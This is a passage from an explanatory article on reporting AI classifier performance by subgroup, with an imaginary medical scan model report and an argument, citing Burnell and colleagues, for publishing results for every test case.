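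If the hospital that sends its rare scans to doctors saw a similar seven-point drop, the doctors' accuracy on those scans would fall from 84% to 77%, and total mistakes would rise from 50 to 64. This is still fewer than A's 80, but the hospital should measure the doctors' accuracy with the referral message in place. A trial should also count missed disease separately from false alarms, since a referral system could reduce one while increasing the other.

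### An example of a model report

A model report should give hospitals the figures they need for these decisions. The imaginary report below, on classifier B, divides the 2,000 scans by both type and scanner. Half the patients in each group have the disease.

| Group | Scans | Correct | Accuracy (95% interval) | Diseased cases found | Healthy cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common type, new scanner | 1,440 | 1,368 | 95.0% (93–96%) | 677 of 720 | 691 of 720 |
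| Common type, old scanner | 360 | 333 | 92.5% (88–95%) | 162 of 180 | 171 of 180 |
| Rare type, new scanner | 160 | 147 | 91.9% (85–96%) | 71 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Rare type, old scanner | 40 | 32 | 80.0% (61–91%) | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All scans | 2,000 | 1,880 | 94.0% (93–95%) | 924 of 1,000 | 956 of 1,000 |

The intervals for the four groups allow for testing four groups at once. The rest of the report might read as follows:

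| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and test data | Version 2.1; 2,000 scans from five hospitals, none of them used in training; one scan per patient |
| Choice of groups | Fixed before testing. Doctors find the rare type harder to read, and old scanners produce fainter images. |
| Smallest group reported | 30 scans. There were too few rare scans to divide them further by age or sex, so accuracy on those combinations is unknown. |
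| Worst-group accuracy | 80.0%, for rare scans from old scanners |
| Worst accuracy at a minimum share of 10% | 89.5%, with subpopulations defined by scan type and scanner |
| Hardest split tried | 86% (430 of 500 scans), from retraining the model without one hospital's data and testing it there. The other four hospitals scored 91% to 94%. |
| Doctors on the same scans | 168 of the 200 rare scans correct, including 33 of the 40 from old scanners |
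| Label check | Two doctors relabelled the 40 rare scans from old scanners and found no errors. |
| Limits of use | A doctor should read rare scans from old scanners without the classifier. Other scanner models and patients under 18 are untested. Repeat the tests after any update. |

The 89.5% accuracy on all rare scans hid a weaker result on old scanners. B was tested on only 40 rare scans from old scanners, so its true accuracy on such scans could be anywhere from 61% to 91%. The restriction is a precaution until the developer has tested B on more of them. B also missed 6 of the 20 diseased patients in this group, which the accuracy figure does not show.

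The three worst-case figures need separate labels because a hospital would use them differently. The 80.0% is the accuracy on a small group that the hospital can watch for, while the 89.5% is an average over all the rare scans. The 86% indicates how well the same learning method might do at a hospital whose data was not used in training.

A hospital can also use the group table to estimate accuracy for its own mix of cases. If it has only old scanners and a quarter of its scans are of the rare type, it should expect about 89% accuracy (0.75 × 92.5 + 0.25 × 80).

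### Publishing the result for every case

Even a good table of results by group depends on which groups its author chose. Burnell and colleagues therefore urge researchers to publish the result for every test case, along with breakdowns by the features that affect performance. They also recommend designing tests to vary those features systematically, describing each test case, and reporting the results of each cross-validation split separately.

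With results for every case, a hospital could calculate accuracy for groups that the developer had not considered and see whether two classifiers make the same mistakes. A and B could share anywhere from 0 to 39 mistakes, given only their group figures. With two possible diagnoses, the classifiers disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If they shared no mistakes, sending every disagreement to a doctor would catch all their mistakes, but the doctor would have to review 200 scans. If they shared 39, the doctor would review only 122 scans, but those 39 mistakes would go unnoticed.

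Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences published their full evaluation results. That figure is too old to show how common the practice is now. More recently, HELM's developers published the result for every case in their large set of tests for language models, but two 2026 studies described earlier left out basic information. The study of face classifiers did not state its minimum group size, and the study of tabular foundation models did not report overall accuracy.

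Burnell and colleagues attribute the lack of detail partly to competition for the highest average score, strict page limits at conferences, and researchers' fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish new findings first. They suggest that journals and funders require results for each case, and that researchers get credit when others use those results. European law will require documentation for high-risk systems, but it is meant for the authorities and need not include results for every case.

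Privacy sometimes prevents publication, particularly with medical records. A developer could then publish a table with finer groups or let an independent evaluator examine the cases under a confidentiality agreement. Anyone who searches published results for weak groups needs to allow for groups that look weak only by chance. The developer can help by releasing half the cases at first and keeping the rest to test what others find.
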